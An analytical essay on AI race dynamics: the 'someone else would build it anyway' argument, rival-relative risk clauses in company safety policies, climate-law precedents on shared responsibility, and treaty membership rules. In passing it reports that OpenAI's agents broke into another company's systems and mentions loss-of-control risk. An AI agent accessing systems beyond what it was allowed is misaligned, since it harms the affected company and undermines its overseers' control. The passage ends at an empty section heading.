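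*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that letting players share how they felt about the game and its prospects improved results, even in culturally mixed groups. This communication had no effect on genuine free riders. That matters less when other players can make up the shortfall than under a weakest-link rule, where one free rider can determine the outcome for everyone.

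### From players to governments

In all these games, how careful people were depended on what they expected others to do. Students bought half as many chips when the threshold became uncertain, and chose low effort in large groups but high effort with the same partner each round. An observer therefore couldn't have measured each player's contribution in isolation and added up the results. States may be just as dependent on one another, but the size of the effect in a game is weak evidence of its size between governments.

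Governments have expert advisers, who might stop a state from wasting a chance to cooperate. But advisers who calculate the national interest carefully might also lead a state to contribute less than the students did. With a threshold between 100 and 200 chips, groups bought 77 on average, even though a purely self-interested student should have bought none.

Players in the race saw each rival's move after every round. Intelligence agencies can't give states that certainty, so a state might respond to an Unsafe move its rival never made, or miss one it did make. Each group in the threshold games made its real decision only once, whereas states deal with one another for decades and can link AI to trade or arms control. That history could support trust, as it did for the fixed pairs, or leave the enmity that makes racing more dangerous.

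The players also had only a few possible moves, none of which let them attack a rival. War games, in which participants play governments responding to an unfolding scenario, can include attacks. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, cites a war game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which states that were falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The explanation offered is that, without an earlier treaty protecting their autonomy, these states could see the leader's deployment of superintelligence as a threat to their existence.

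This is evidence that people find such an attack plausible, but it doesn't show how likely one is, because participants in a war game don't face the consequences of a real war. It does point to a risk that the laboratory games leave out. A state leading the race could develop AI with perfect safety and still raise the total risk by frightening a rival into attacking. Adding up each state's possible AI accidents would miss that danger.

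## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

A government could accept that racing is dangerous and still defend its own AI programme by arguing that it adds no risk, because another state would build the same system if it stopped. This is the replaceability argument. People inside AI companies reason in a similar way. Choe (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* that Joe Benton, who had just resigned from a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because the companies may take part in enormous harm if they continue, and if they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place".

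The argument is strongest when someone else would build the AI less carefully. A careful state ought to build it in that case, because stopping would make everyone less safe.

Suppose state A can build an advanced system with a 5% risk of catastrophe. If A abstains, there is a 90% chance that state B builds one instead, with a 10% risk. Abstaining then carries a 9% risk, so A seems to reduce the risk by 4 percentage points by building. But if B were only 40% likely to build, abstaining would carry a 4% risk, and A would add 1 point by building.

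In general, if A's system carries a risk a, B's carries a risk b, and B would step in with probability p, A reduces the risk by building only if

p > a / b.

The cutoff in this example is 50%. If B were five times as reckless as A, the cutoff would be 20%, so A could justify building even if B probably wouldn't build. If B were as careful as A, the cutoff would be 100%, and A could never reduce the risk by building. The argument therefore works only if the rival is both less careful than A and likely enough to build.

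B can argue the same way. Suppose each state thinks its own system carries a 5% risk, the other's carries a 10% risk, and the other is 90% likely to build. Both then build, and each believes it has cut the risk by 4 points. If their accidents are independent and each is right about its own system, the total risk is 9.75%. If each is right about the other's system, the total is 19%. If both had abstained, and no third state had stepped in, the risk would have been zero. Each state's prediction that the other would build came true only because both acted on it.

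### Four claims in one sentence

"Someone else would build it anyway" combines four claims: that the same system would still exist, that it would exist just as soon, that it would be no safer, and that the state's programme doesn't affect anyone else's pace. The table changes the assumptions of the first example. It treats accidents as independent where both states build.

| Assumption | Risk if A abstains | Risk if A builds | Effect of building |
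|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.0% | 5.0% | −4.0 points |
| B is only 40% likely to build | 4.0% | 5.0% | +1.0 |
| B builds three years later, and its risk falls by a fifth each year | 4.6% | 5.0% | +0.4 |
| B is as careful as A | 4.5% | 5.0% | +0.5 |
| B is 90% likely to build whatever A does | 9.0% | 13.6% | +4.6 |
| As above, but B rushes to catch up, which raises its risk to 15% | 9.0% | 17.8% | +8.8 |

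The last two rows weaken the argument most. The original example assumes that A's system replaces B's, so that once A has built, B either doesn't build or can't do any harm. This might be true if the first system settles the outcome for everyone. Otherwise the world has two dangerous systems instead of one. For A to build without raising the overall risk, its programme would have to cut B's chance of building from 90% to about 42%, but a rival's programme more often makes a state speed up.

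The claims are also in tension, because the more certain A is that B will build regardless, the less plausible it is that A's building will stop B.

### Philosophers on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his cases, a scientist considers a job developing chemical or biological weapons and reasons that somebody else will take it if they don't.

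Glover's best-known example concerns a different excuse, that one's own part is too small to matter. In it, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so the next time each bandit takes one bean from every villager. No bandit now harms anyone noticeably, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one.

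This answers a state that calls its share of the risk tiny, but not one that says another state would take its place. If a bandit stays home and a substitute goes instead, the villagers lose just as many beans. In such cases, Glover looked to side effects, like an act's influence on other people. The last row of the table lists those side effects for AI.

Bernard Williams had described a similar case two years earlier. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job in a weapons laboratory that will otherwise go to a more zealous man. Williams thought it too quick to conclude that George must take it, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. That seems a weaker reason for a government, whose main duty is to protect people rather than to avoid doing wrong itself. But it still matters, because if A builds a system that kills millions, A has killed them, and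 its only defence is a forecast that B would have built one anyway, which nobody can check.

Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that an act that probably makes no difference can still be wrong, because it may have some chance of making a large difference and its expected effect can therefore be bad enough. Julia Nefsky replied that some harms have no threshold that a single act could cross, and later argued that a person can help prevent a harm without making a difference to whether it happens. Kagan's approach fits the choice between building and abstaining well, since the whole dispute is about the size of p.

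### Company rules that refer to rivals

AI companies have put a version of replaceability into their safety policies. They often assess a model's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond a baseline. The baseline can be a world without AI, the company's previous model, or the models competitors have already released. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

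Meta's February 2025 framework has the starkest test, rating a model "critical" only if a given catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Overdetermination is a problem here too. If two companies each released a model that could help terrorists build the same weapon, neither model would meet the test, because the terrorists could use the other one.

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition sets a minimum that falls if the rival's safeguards weaken. If safeguards could be scored out of 100 and a rival dropped from 90 to 40, a score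 of 41 would satisfy that condition. The clause dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its *Path to Astra* shows the company still applying it in September.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that it would then add little to the risk itself. On 24 February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

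Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version found, took effect on 8 July and keeps the reasoning of the rewrite. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic now separates its own commitments, which hold whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own.

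Anthropic (2026) also explained that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments to act, and that the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable states' hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

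Anthropic's policy limits how the company can use the argument. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. When Anthropic thinks industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on this argument, it must also publish how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to press for regulation. An April revision made explicit that the company can still choose to pause.

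In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them, but now starts from looser ones and will add stricter ones if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. They worry that dropping the promise to pause makes an unacceptably risky release more likely, and that other companies will weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic. On balance they still prefer the new policy, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and would rather it be honest about that. Keeping the old exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards would also have given it a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.

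### Small steps and moving baselines

A company would need to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it before it could safely lower its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can know either. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a capability threshold, and rivals keep some of their safeguards secret.

Even with perfect information, a second unsafe model can add risk. A terrorist might not know which model is the least protected, or might find switching inconvenient, and so use a famous model whose safeguards were just weakened. Two models with different strengths may be more useful to an attacker than either alone. Harms such as bad medical advice grow with the number of users. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues note that two models with a 1% risk each could double the chance of disaster compared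 with one. The "someone else would build it" argument is strongest when one release already gives everyone the same dangerous ability (the "one is enough" case).

Another problem is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose a rule allows any model that adds less than one percentage point of risk to what is already available. Twenty models that each add half a point would all pass, and together they would add ten points. A company that wanted to release a model four points more dangerous could reach that level over eight releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern when the baseline includes the most dangerous models already on the market, and finds that developers often don't make clear which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that traditional safety engineering assesses the likelihood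 and severity of harm before and after precautions. Comparing each model only with the last one can hide a rise in the absolute level of risk.

Some critics reject this whole approach for dangers on this scale. A laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic would not become acceptable because another laboratory was equally careless. And if ten developers shared a 30% risk of catastrophe evenly, each would account for 3 percentage points, far more than any regulator would tolerate from a power station. This calculation assumes that the risks roughly add up. When the total is very large, one developer's marginal contribution can be much smaller than its even share, as in the earlier case where a third developer added only 2.88 points to a risk above 86%. A company could then pass a marginal test because the total risk was already so high.

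These critics also object that the approach discourages cooperation, since it treats every other developer's recklessness as a fact of nature.

A company, like a state, should still decide what to do next based on how much its choice would change the risk. But it is a mistake to use the same figure to decide whether the industry as a whole is safe enough.

Competitive pressure is the main reason companies give for not slowing down alone. Fortune reported in July 2026 that experts thought a company that slowed down alone would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. The following month, OpenAI on its own stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into another company's systems and it had early evidence that its next model might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*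 (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold. A few weeks' delay sets a company back much less than the open-ended pause that Anthropic fears, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, but it does show that whether a company can stop alone depends on how long the stop would last.

### The argument in Washington and Beijing

American officials make this argument mostly in terms of power. When reporters asked President Trump in September 2026 about slowing down, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he also thought winning would help address the risks, which is closer to the claim that a careful state should build first. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make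 the country lose its edge over China.

Even Anthropic's chief executive, who wants to slow down, called the possibility that China would carry on the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports this and the Chinese response. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, criticised fear-mongering and confrontation, and called for AI that benefits everyone. He didn't argue that America would build dangerous AI if China stopped. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, made the American argument in reverse, predicting that no company would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said that Americans assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others.

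If each side expects the other to break any promise to slow down, both will think it almost certain that the other would build the system anyway. Neither forecast is independent evidence of what the other side would do under an agreement that inspectors could check.

### How quickly would a rival catch up?

Chinese developers are close behind American ones. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. Qi also cites JPMorgan's judgment that models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had come close to the American frontier. Both sources support the claim that a similar system would soon follow an American one.

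They are weaker evidence of what would happen if the American developers stopped. A follower can learn from the leader's published results, and American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Without a leader, the follower might be much slower. To that extent, a short lag is evidence that the leader sets the follower's pace, which contradicts the fourth claim.

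The follower's pace also depends on policy. Qi reports that Amodei urged the United States to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to crack down on distillation. An American official who supports such measures expects them to slow China down, and so can't also treat as fixed how quickly China would build what the United States chose not to build.

Replacement is probably more likely between leading companies in the same country, which can buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of researchers. Suppose two American companies, working separately, were each within weeks of building a model that could break into almost any computer network. If one held back, the other would still build its model, so one company's restraint would achieve little. But a single American rule could bind both, and the fact that both were weeks away would not show how soon a Chinese company could build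 such a model.

The most famous test of the argument is the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and fear of a German bomb drew many scientists into the American project. By 1942 Germany had given up on producing a bomb before the war ended, and in late 1944 Allied investigators found strong evidence of this in captured papers. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around that time, once he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

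Another state did build the bomb, though it wasn't the one the scientists had feared. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Someone else would probably have built the bomb eventually, but the American project influenced how soon the Soviet Union did. In 1942 a Soviet physicist became suspicious because Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he urged Stalin to start work on a bomb. Spies supplied the American design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied, and Stalin gave the programme top priority after Hiroshima.

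It was reasonable to start the US atomic bomb project, because in 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb. The mistake was continuing after a German bomb had become less likely. A state that justifies a project by arguing that a rival would build the same thing anyway should set dates for checking whether the rival is still likely to do so, and decide in advance what evidence would lead it to end its own project.

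A government that builds only because a less careful rival would take its place should also be willing to promise that it will stop if its rivals verifiably do. Anthropic's policy contains a limited version of such a promise. If every competitor with a comparably powerful model can make a strong case that it has contained the danger, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay its own work until it has done so, though it warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition is met. A government that builds in order to win has a reason to refuse such a promise, because its rival's decision to stop would make winning easier.

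## How courts treat a state that says its share makes no difference

Governments and companies have also argued in court that cutting their greenhouse gas emissions would change nothing. In 2019, courts rejected this defence from a state that claimed its share of global emissions was tiny, and from a mining company that claimed other coal would replace its own.

### The Dutch share of global emissions

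Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for doing too little about climate change. Lower courts ordered the government to cut emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government appealed, arguing among other things that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on global temperature and that the Netherlands couldn't solve a global problem alone. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019).

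The judges relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. These rights oblige a government to protect its residents from real and immediate risks. The judges held that climate change is such a risk even though the worst harm may be decades away, and that each state therefore has to do "its part".

The judges rejected the small-share defence partly because any state could use it. If a country could escape its duty by pointing to other countries or to its own small share, few countries could be called to account. The judges also pointed out that the world can emit only a limited amount more before warming becomes dangerous. Every cut leaves more room within that limit, so "no reduction is negligible".

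The argument about the limit works because emissions add up. It fails for AI if accidents coincide, as in the earlier example where state A could stop without lowering the total risk. The argument about evasion doesn't depend on how contributions combine. It may even be stronger when risk is overdetermined, because every state could then truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve nothing. But it assumes that one state's restraint does no harm, which may be false for a careful state if the first AI system to succeed settles the outcome.

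The judges were much more cautious about how large the Dutch share should be. They said that states should settle their shares by political agreement, and that courts could enforce only a clear minimum. They found that minimum in a 2007 IPCC scenario in which wealthy countries as a group cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020. Governments had endorsed that range at successive climate conferences, and the court held the Netherlands to the bottom of it, 25%. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands* lists the order as implemented.

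### Coal that other mines would supply

The planned Rocky Hill mine in New South Wales would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years, according to the legal database InforMEA. Planning authorities refused permission, and the company, Gloucester Resources, appealed. It argued that other mines would supply the same customers, so refusing permission wouldn't reduce emissions. Judge Brian Preston of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales dismissed the appeal in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019).

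According to AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019), expert evidence allowed Preston to dismiss this "market substitution" defence. He thought other mines might not fill the gap. He added that an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical mine elsewhere might have the same one. Climate Change Laws of the World's *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* reports that he was also unpersuaded by the theoretical possibility that other projects would offset the mine's emissions.

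The substitution defence is hard for a coal company to win because other mines would have to replace all of the lost output. If they had replaced 80% of Rocky Hill's output, refusing permission would still have kept 4.2 million tonnes of coal in the ground. An AI developer could have a better case, since a rival either builds a dangerous system or doesn't. Preston's reasoning seems less persuasive when the rival is a few weeks from finishing than when its project is speculative.

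The case is a weaker precedent than it may look. Walker (2019), in a talk for lawyers, stressed that this was a planning appeal on the merits, so Preston was deciding whether the mine should go ahead, not whether officials had acted lawfully. Thomas, Bateman and Reid (2019), in *After the (coal) dust settles*, argue that the mine's social and visual impacts were the more substantive reason for refusing it. Still, the climate reasoning had some influence. In September 2019 a state commission rejected another large coal mine, Bylong, on similar grounds, according to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*.

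A regulator that licensed large AI training runs could borrow the courts' approach to evidence and require a developer who says a rival would build the same system to prove it.

### Many states causing one harm

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, answered the General Assembly's questions about states' legal duties on climate change. Its answer isn't binding (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025), but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance.

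The Court held that every state has a duty to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. A state meets this duty if it uses all the means reasonably available to it, even if the harm still happens. Due diligence includes regulating private companies, seeking out scientific information, assessing risks in advance and sometimes consulting other states. The more likely and serious the harm, the more care a state has to take.

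The Court said this duty can apply when many states cause a harm together, even if it is difficult "to identify a specific share of responsibility of any particular State". It disagreed with participants who argued that the duty covers only direct harm across a border, such as fumes from a smelter drifting into the next country. The duty can also cover an activity that would be insignificant in isolation, and states have to assess how their activities might add to those of others. If the same duty applied to AI, a state couldn't excuse itself merely by showing that its own computing power was below the threshold for danger.

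The Court drew its account of due diligence partly from its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia. It had held that a state breaches its duty if it fails to do what it can to prevent genocide, even if it can prove that its efforts would not have worked, because several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. The Court found that Serbia had breached this duty over the massacre at Srebrenica, but it awarded no compensation because the evidence didn't show that Serbian action would have stopped the killing.

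The Court drew the same distinction in its 2025 opinion. A state can be responsible for breaching its duty whether or not the breach caused any damage, but to obtain compensation, an injured state has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. Some participants had said that nobody could prove such a link for climate change, and others that courts should presume it. The Court rejected both positions and left causation to be decided case by case. It added that a state isn't exempt from paying just because its conduct was one of several causes.

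Dividing the damage is easier for emissions than it would be for AI because, as the Court noted, scientists can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present.

### Article 47 and the polluted river

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out general rules on state responsibility in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Article 47 covers cases where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. An injured state may hold any of them responsible, but it can't recover more than its total loss. A state that pays may have a claim against the others.

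Suppose two states run a joint AI project and break their obligations by releasing a system that does $10 billion of damage in a third state. The third state could bring its claim against either, but it couldn't collect $10 billion from each. The two partners would have to settle their shares between themselves.

Rival AI programmes are usually separate acts, so Article 47 wouldn't cover them. The Commission's commentary, which the Dutch Supreme Court quoted in *Urgenda*, gives the example of several states that separately discharge pollutants into a river. Each is responsible for its own conduct, judged by its own obligations. In a 2007 award in a dispute over the Channel Tunnel, the tribunal quoted the commentary's view that separate responsibility is the general rule. The commentary doesn't recognise a general rule that each state is liable for the whole damage, but it doesn't exclude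 such liability in particular cases.

Article 47 doesn't explain how to calculate shares. The commentary mentions the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, which deals with contributions between states. When two states' objects collide in space and injure a third state, that convention divides the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish how much each was at fault. An AI treaty could adopt the same fallback, which would be simple to apply but could make a careful state pay as much as a reckless one.

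### Mines that someone else may have laid

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters between the mainland and the Greek island of Corfu. The explosions killed and injured sailors and badly damaged both ships. Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The International Court of Justice (1949) found insufficient evidence for this and concluded that the minelayers remained unknown.

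The Court held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. It inferred this knowledge from Albania's close watch on the channel and from expert evidence about the minelaying, since control of the waters didn't by itself show that Albania knew what happened in them. The Court's experts estimated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, in places only about 500 metres from the shore. To test whether lookouts would have noticed, the experts sent out a small, blacked-out ship on a moonless night, and observers at one of the lookout posts could see and hear it.

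On the day of the explosions, an Albanian lookout reported the British ships almost two hours before the first one hit a mine, which was enough time to warn them. The Court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. It later ordered Albania to pay £843,947 of the £875,000 that Britain had claimed.

Without the mines there would have been no explosions, and if Albania had warned the ships, they could have turned back. The minelayer and Albania therefore each have a marginal contribution equal to the whole harm, and the two contributions add up to twice the total. The Shapley value would assign half to each. The Court held Albania liable for the full loss, with no reduction for the unknown minelayer's part in it.

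A similar case could arise with AI. Suppose a government learns that a foreign group is using data centres on its territory to prepare an attack on another country's power grid. If the government stays silent, it could be responsible for the damage even though it built nothing, and its share of the world's AI development would be irrelevant.

Albania's surveillance was the main evidence against it, which could give a government a reason not to look closely at what its AI companies do. The 2025 opinion partly removes that reason, because due diligence on climate change requires states to look for the information they need to assess a risk.

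### Due diligence for AI

The advisory opinion is about the environment, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to AI. This seems possible, because the opinion builds on the Corfu Channel judgment, which wasn't about the environment. A court would find it harder to decide how much care the law requires. The Court set a strict standard for the climate because the IPCC's reports leave no doubt that the risk is real. Experts on AI disagree much more about the risk of catastrophe. But the Court also said that a state would breach its duty if it disregarded plausible indications of a risk, so scientific disagreement wouldn't justify doing nothing.

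If accidents coincide, state A's marginal contribution is zero as long as B continues. A would still have to take reasonable precautions, and a court could find it in breach without calculating anyone's share. Due diligence might require A to test its systems, protect them from theft and warn other states about dangerous results, but it wouldn't necessarily require A to stop. A government that believes a rival would build the same system anyway could take all these precautions while continuing its own programme.

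The standard also depends on what each state can do. A wealthy state with good scientists might breach its duty with a 10% chance of failure if it could have achieved 5%, while a poorer state with a 40% chance might meet its duty if it did all it could. That is fair to the poorer state, but under a weakest-link rule that state poses most of the danger. The Court's requirement of more care for more serious risks would raise the standard for the poorer state, and the Court said that limited means can't justify a general exemption. Even so, the law may excuse the state that most needs to improve, unless others help it.

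Courts could do little to set exact limits on AI. The Dutch judges could enforce a 25% emissions cut because scientists had calculated a range and governments had repeatedly endorsed it. No such figure exists for how much computing power a state may use or how much risk it may create. The 2025 opinion also leaves such limits to governments, which must cooperate to agree on targets or a method for determining contributions. A court could more easily enforce a minimum standard such as testing before deployment, particularly if most states with advanced AI already required it.

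A more serious problem is that compensation claims come after the harm. Victims of a limited accident can bring one, but nobody would be left to do so after human extinction. Other disasters would leave survivors but cause more damage than anyone could pay for. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that catastrophic AI harm would exceed what any single state could remedy. Tran considers pooled compensation funds, which can pay victims without anyone first having to prove who was at fault. Such funds would avoid disputes over shares, but if governments backed them, taxpayers could end up covering the losses while companies kept the profits.

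A state can face a claim for breaching its duty before any damage occurs. The Court said that any state may demand an end to a breach of the duty to protect the climate, because states owe that duty to the whole international community. The same would hold for AI if courts recognised a similar duty. But the Court can decide disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. Even a judgment may not bring quick compliance. Albania, for example, didn't settle Britain's claim until 1992. Dutch judges could order their own government to act within a year, but they can't order the governments of the countries where most advanced AI development takes place to do the same.

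## Which states an AI treaty must include

No court can make the United States or China limit its AI programme, so a treaty would bind only the states that chose to join. Which states it must include depends on how the risks each state creates combine.

Suppose five states, D to H, have 8, 6, 4, 1 and 1 units of hazardous AI development. States that join the treaty stop entirely, and the others carry on as before. Under the sum rule, each remaining unit adds one percentage point of risk. Under the weakest-link rule, the risk in percentage points equals the number of units in the largest remaining programme. Under the threshold rule, catastrophe is certain if the remaining programmes total at least 7 units, and impossible otherwise.

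| Members | Sum | Weakest link | Threshold of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% | Catastrophe |
| E, F, G, H | 8% | 8% | Catastrophe |
| D, E | 6% | 4% | Safe |
| D, E, F | 2% | 1% | Safe |
| All five | 0% | 0% | Safe |

A treaty that includes E, F, G and H but not D covers four of the five states and 60% of the development. It removes 60% of the risk under the sum rule and none under the other two. Under the sum rule, negotiators can therefore start with whoever is willing. Under the weakest-link rule, no other signature reduces the risk until D signs, and negotiators eventually need even G and H, unless they can prevent those states from building. Under the threshold rule, D and E are enough.

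The table assumes that states outside the treaty don't react to it. If D and E take risks mainly because they fear each other, the treaty must include both at once. Suppose each would cut back to 2 units if the other did the same, but otherwise neither would change. Under the sum rule, an agreement between them would lower the total from 20 points to 10, while a treaty that stopped F, G and H would lower it only to 14.

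A longer pause needs more member states, even if only the leader's system is dangerous, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because when the leader stops, another state eventually overtakes it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, estimate how long this would take in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

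### Three treaties and their entry rules

Most large treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them (formally accepted their obligations), but the requirements vary widely between treaties.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | In force since | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 1970 | India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
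| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 states with two thirds of world consumption | 1989 | None |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force | Nine of the 44 |

The test-ban negotiators followed weakest-link logic. They made the treaty's entry into force depend on ratification by 44 states that had taken part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors, so any of them might one day have been able to build a bomb. India, which objected to being on the list, never signed, and neither did Pakistan or North Korea. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but haven't ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

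A rule like this gives every named state a veto. If each of 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only about 10%. With two states, it would be about 90%. The test ban has still been of some use. Its monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, but members can't demand an inspection of a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

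The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, needed only three particular states to join, and it took effect within two years. France and China already had nuclear weapons but didn't join until 1992. About 190 states are now members. Of the five outside it, all except South Sudan have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed this. That is a fairly good record if each extra nuclear state adds a little to the risk of war. The same record would be a failure for a treaty on AI systems able to take control worldwide, because a single state outside it might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

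North Korea was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for years before it left, and the treaty requires only three months' notice to withdraw. A state could likewise join an AI treaty, gather chips and expertise, and leave once it was ready to build the AI that the treaty prohibits.

The Montreal Protocol covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Their effects roughly add up, so it made sense to base the rule for when the treaty took effect on shares of consumption. Members also had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. Non-members that could show they were complying were exempt, so the restrictions penalized non-compliance and not simply non-membership.

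Suppose staying out saves a country $10 million a year, but losing access to the whole world market would cost it $20 million a year. Once members make up more than half of that market, joining is cheaper. Each new member gives the remaining outsiders more reason to join. Barrett has argued that limits on trade with non-members were central to the Montreal Protocol's success. The protocol also succeeded because richer members agreed in 1990 to help poorer ones with the costs, after which China and India joined, and because industry found affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance would see no substitute for it, so losing trade might not persuade that government to join.

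Copying the protocol's entry rule could also go wrong. If the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing power and China had 15%, a treaty that needed 11 states with two thirds of the total could take effect with only the United States and ten small countries. That would be reasonable if states' contributions to the risk add up, but if rivalry drives the risk, the treaty would leave out China, one of the two states that matter most.

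### What a known threshold changes

Barrett has argued that a known threshold for catastrophe can turn a free-riding problem into a coordination problem. A state that knows its own withdrawal would cause the catastrophe has a strong reason to stay in the treaty.

Suppose ten states have 10 units of computing power each, and catastrophe is certain at 60 units. If five states stop under a treaty, 50 units remain, which is safe. If one of the five then breaks the agreement, it gains 20 from its AI programme but loses 100 in the catastrophe, so it does better to comply even without sanctions. The treaty only has to give each member confidence that the other four will comply too, and a rule that delays everyone's obligations until the fifth state ratifies can help.

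Barrett's argument doesn't determine which five states should stop. Each state would prefer to be one of the five that continue, and they may bargain over this for a long time.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 20 and 100 units, with every value equally likely. If one member breaks the agreement, the chance of catastrophe rises from 37.5% to 50%. The member loses 12.5 on average from this, less than the 20 it gains, so it leaves. If all five members reason this way, the total returns to 100 units and catastrophe is certain. This is the free riding that Barrett and Dannenberg observed when they hid the exact threshold from students. To prevent it, the treaty would have to reward members or penalise those who leave.

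Proposals for AI treaties show how uncertain the dangerous level is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate any model whose training takes more than a certain number of calculations. The suggested limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a factor of 10,000. They apply to single training runs, not to the combined computing power of all states. If one run above the limit is enough to endanger everyone, the danger follows the weakest-link rule even though the treaty contains a threshold, so a large coalition can't make up for one missing state.

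### Proposals for a binding treaty

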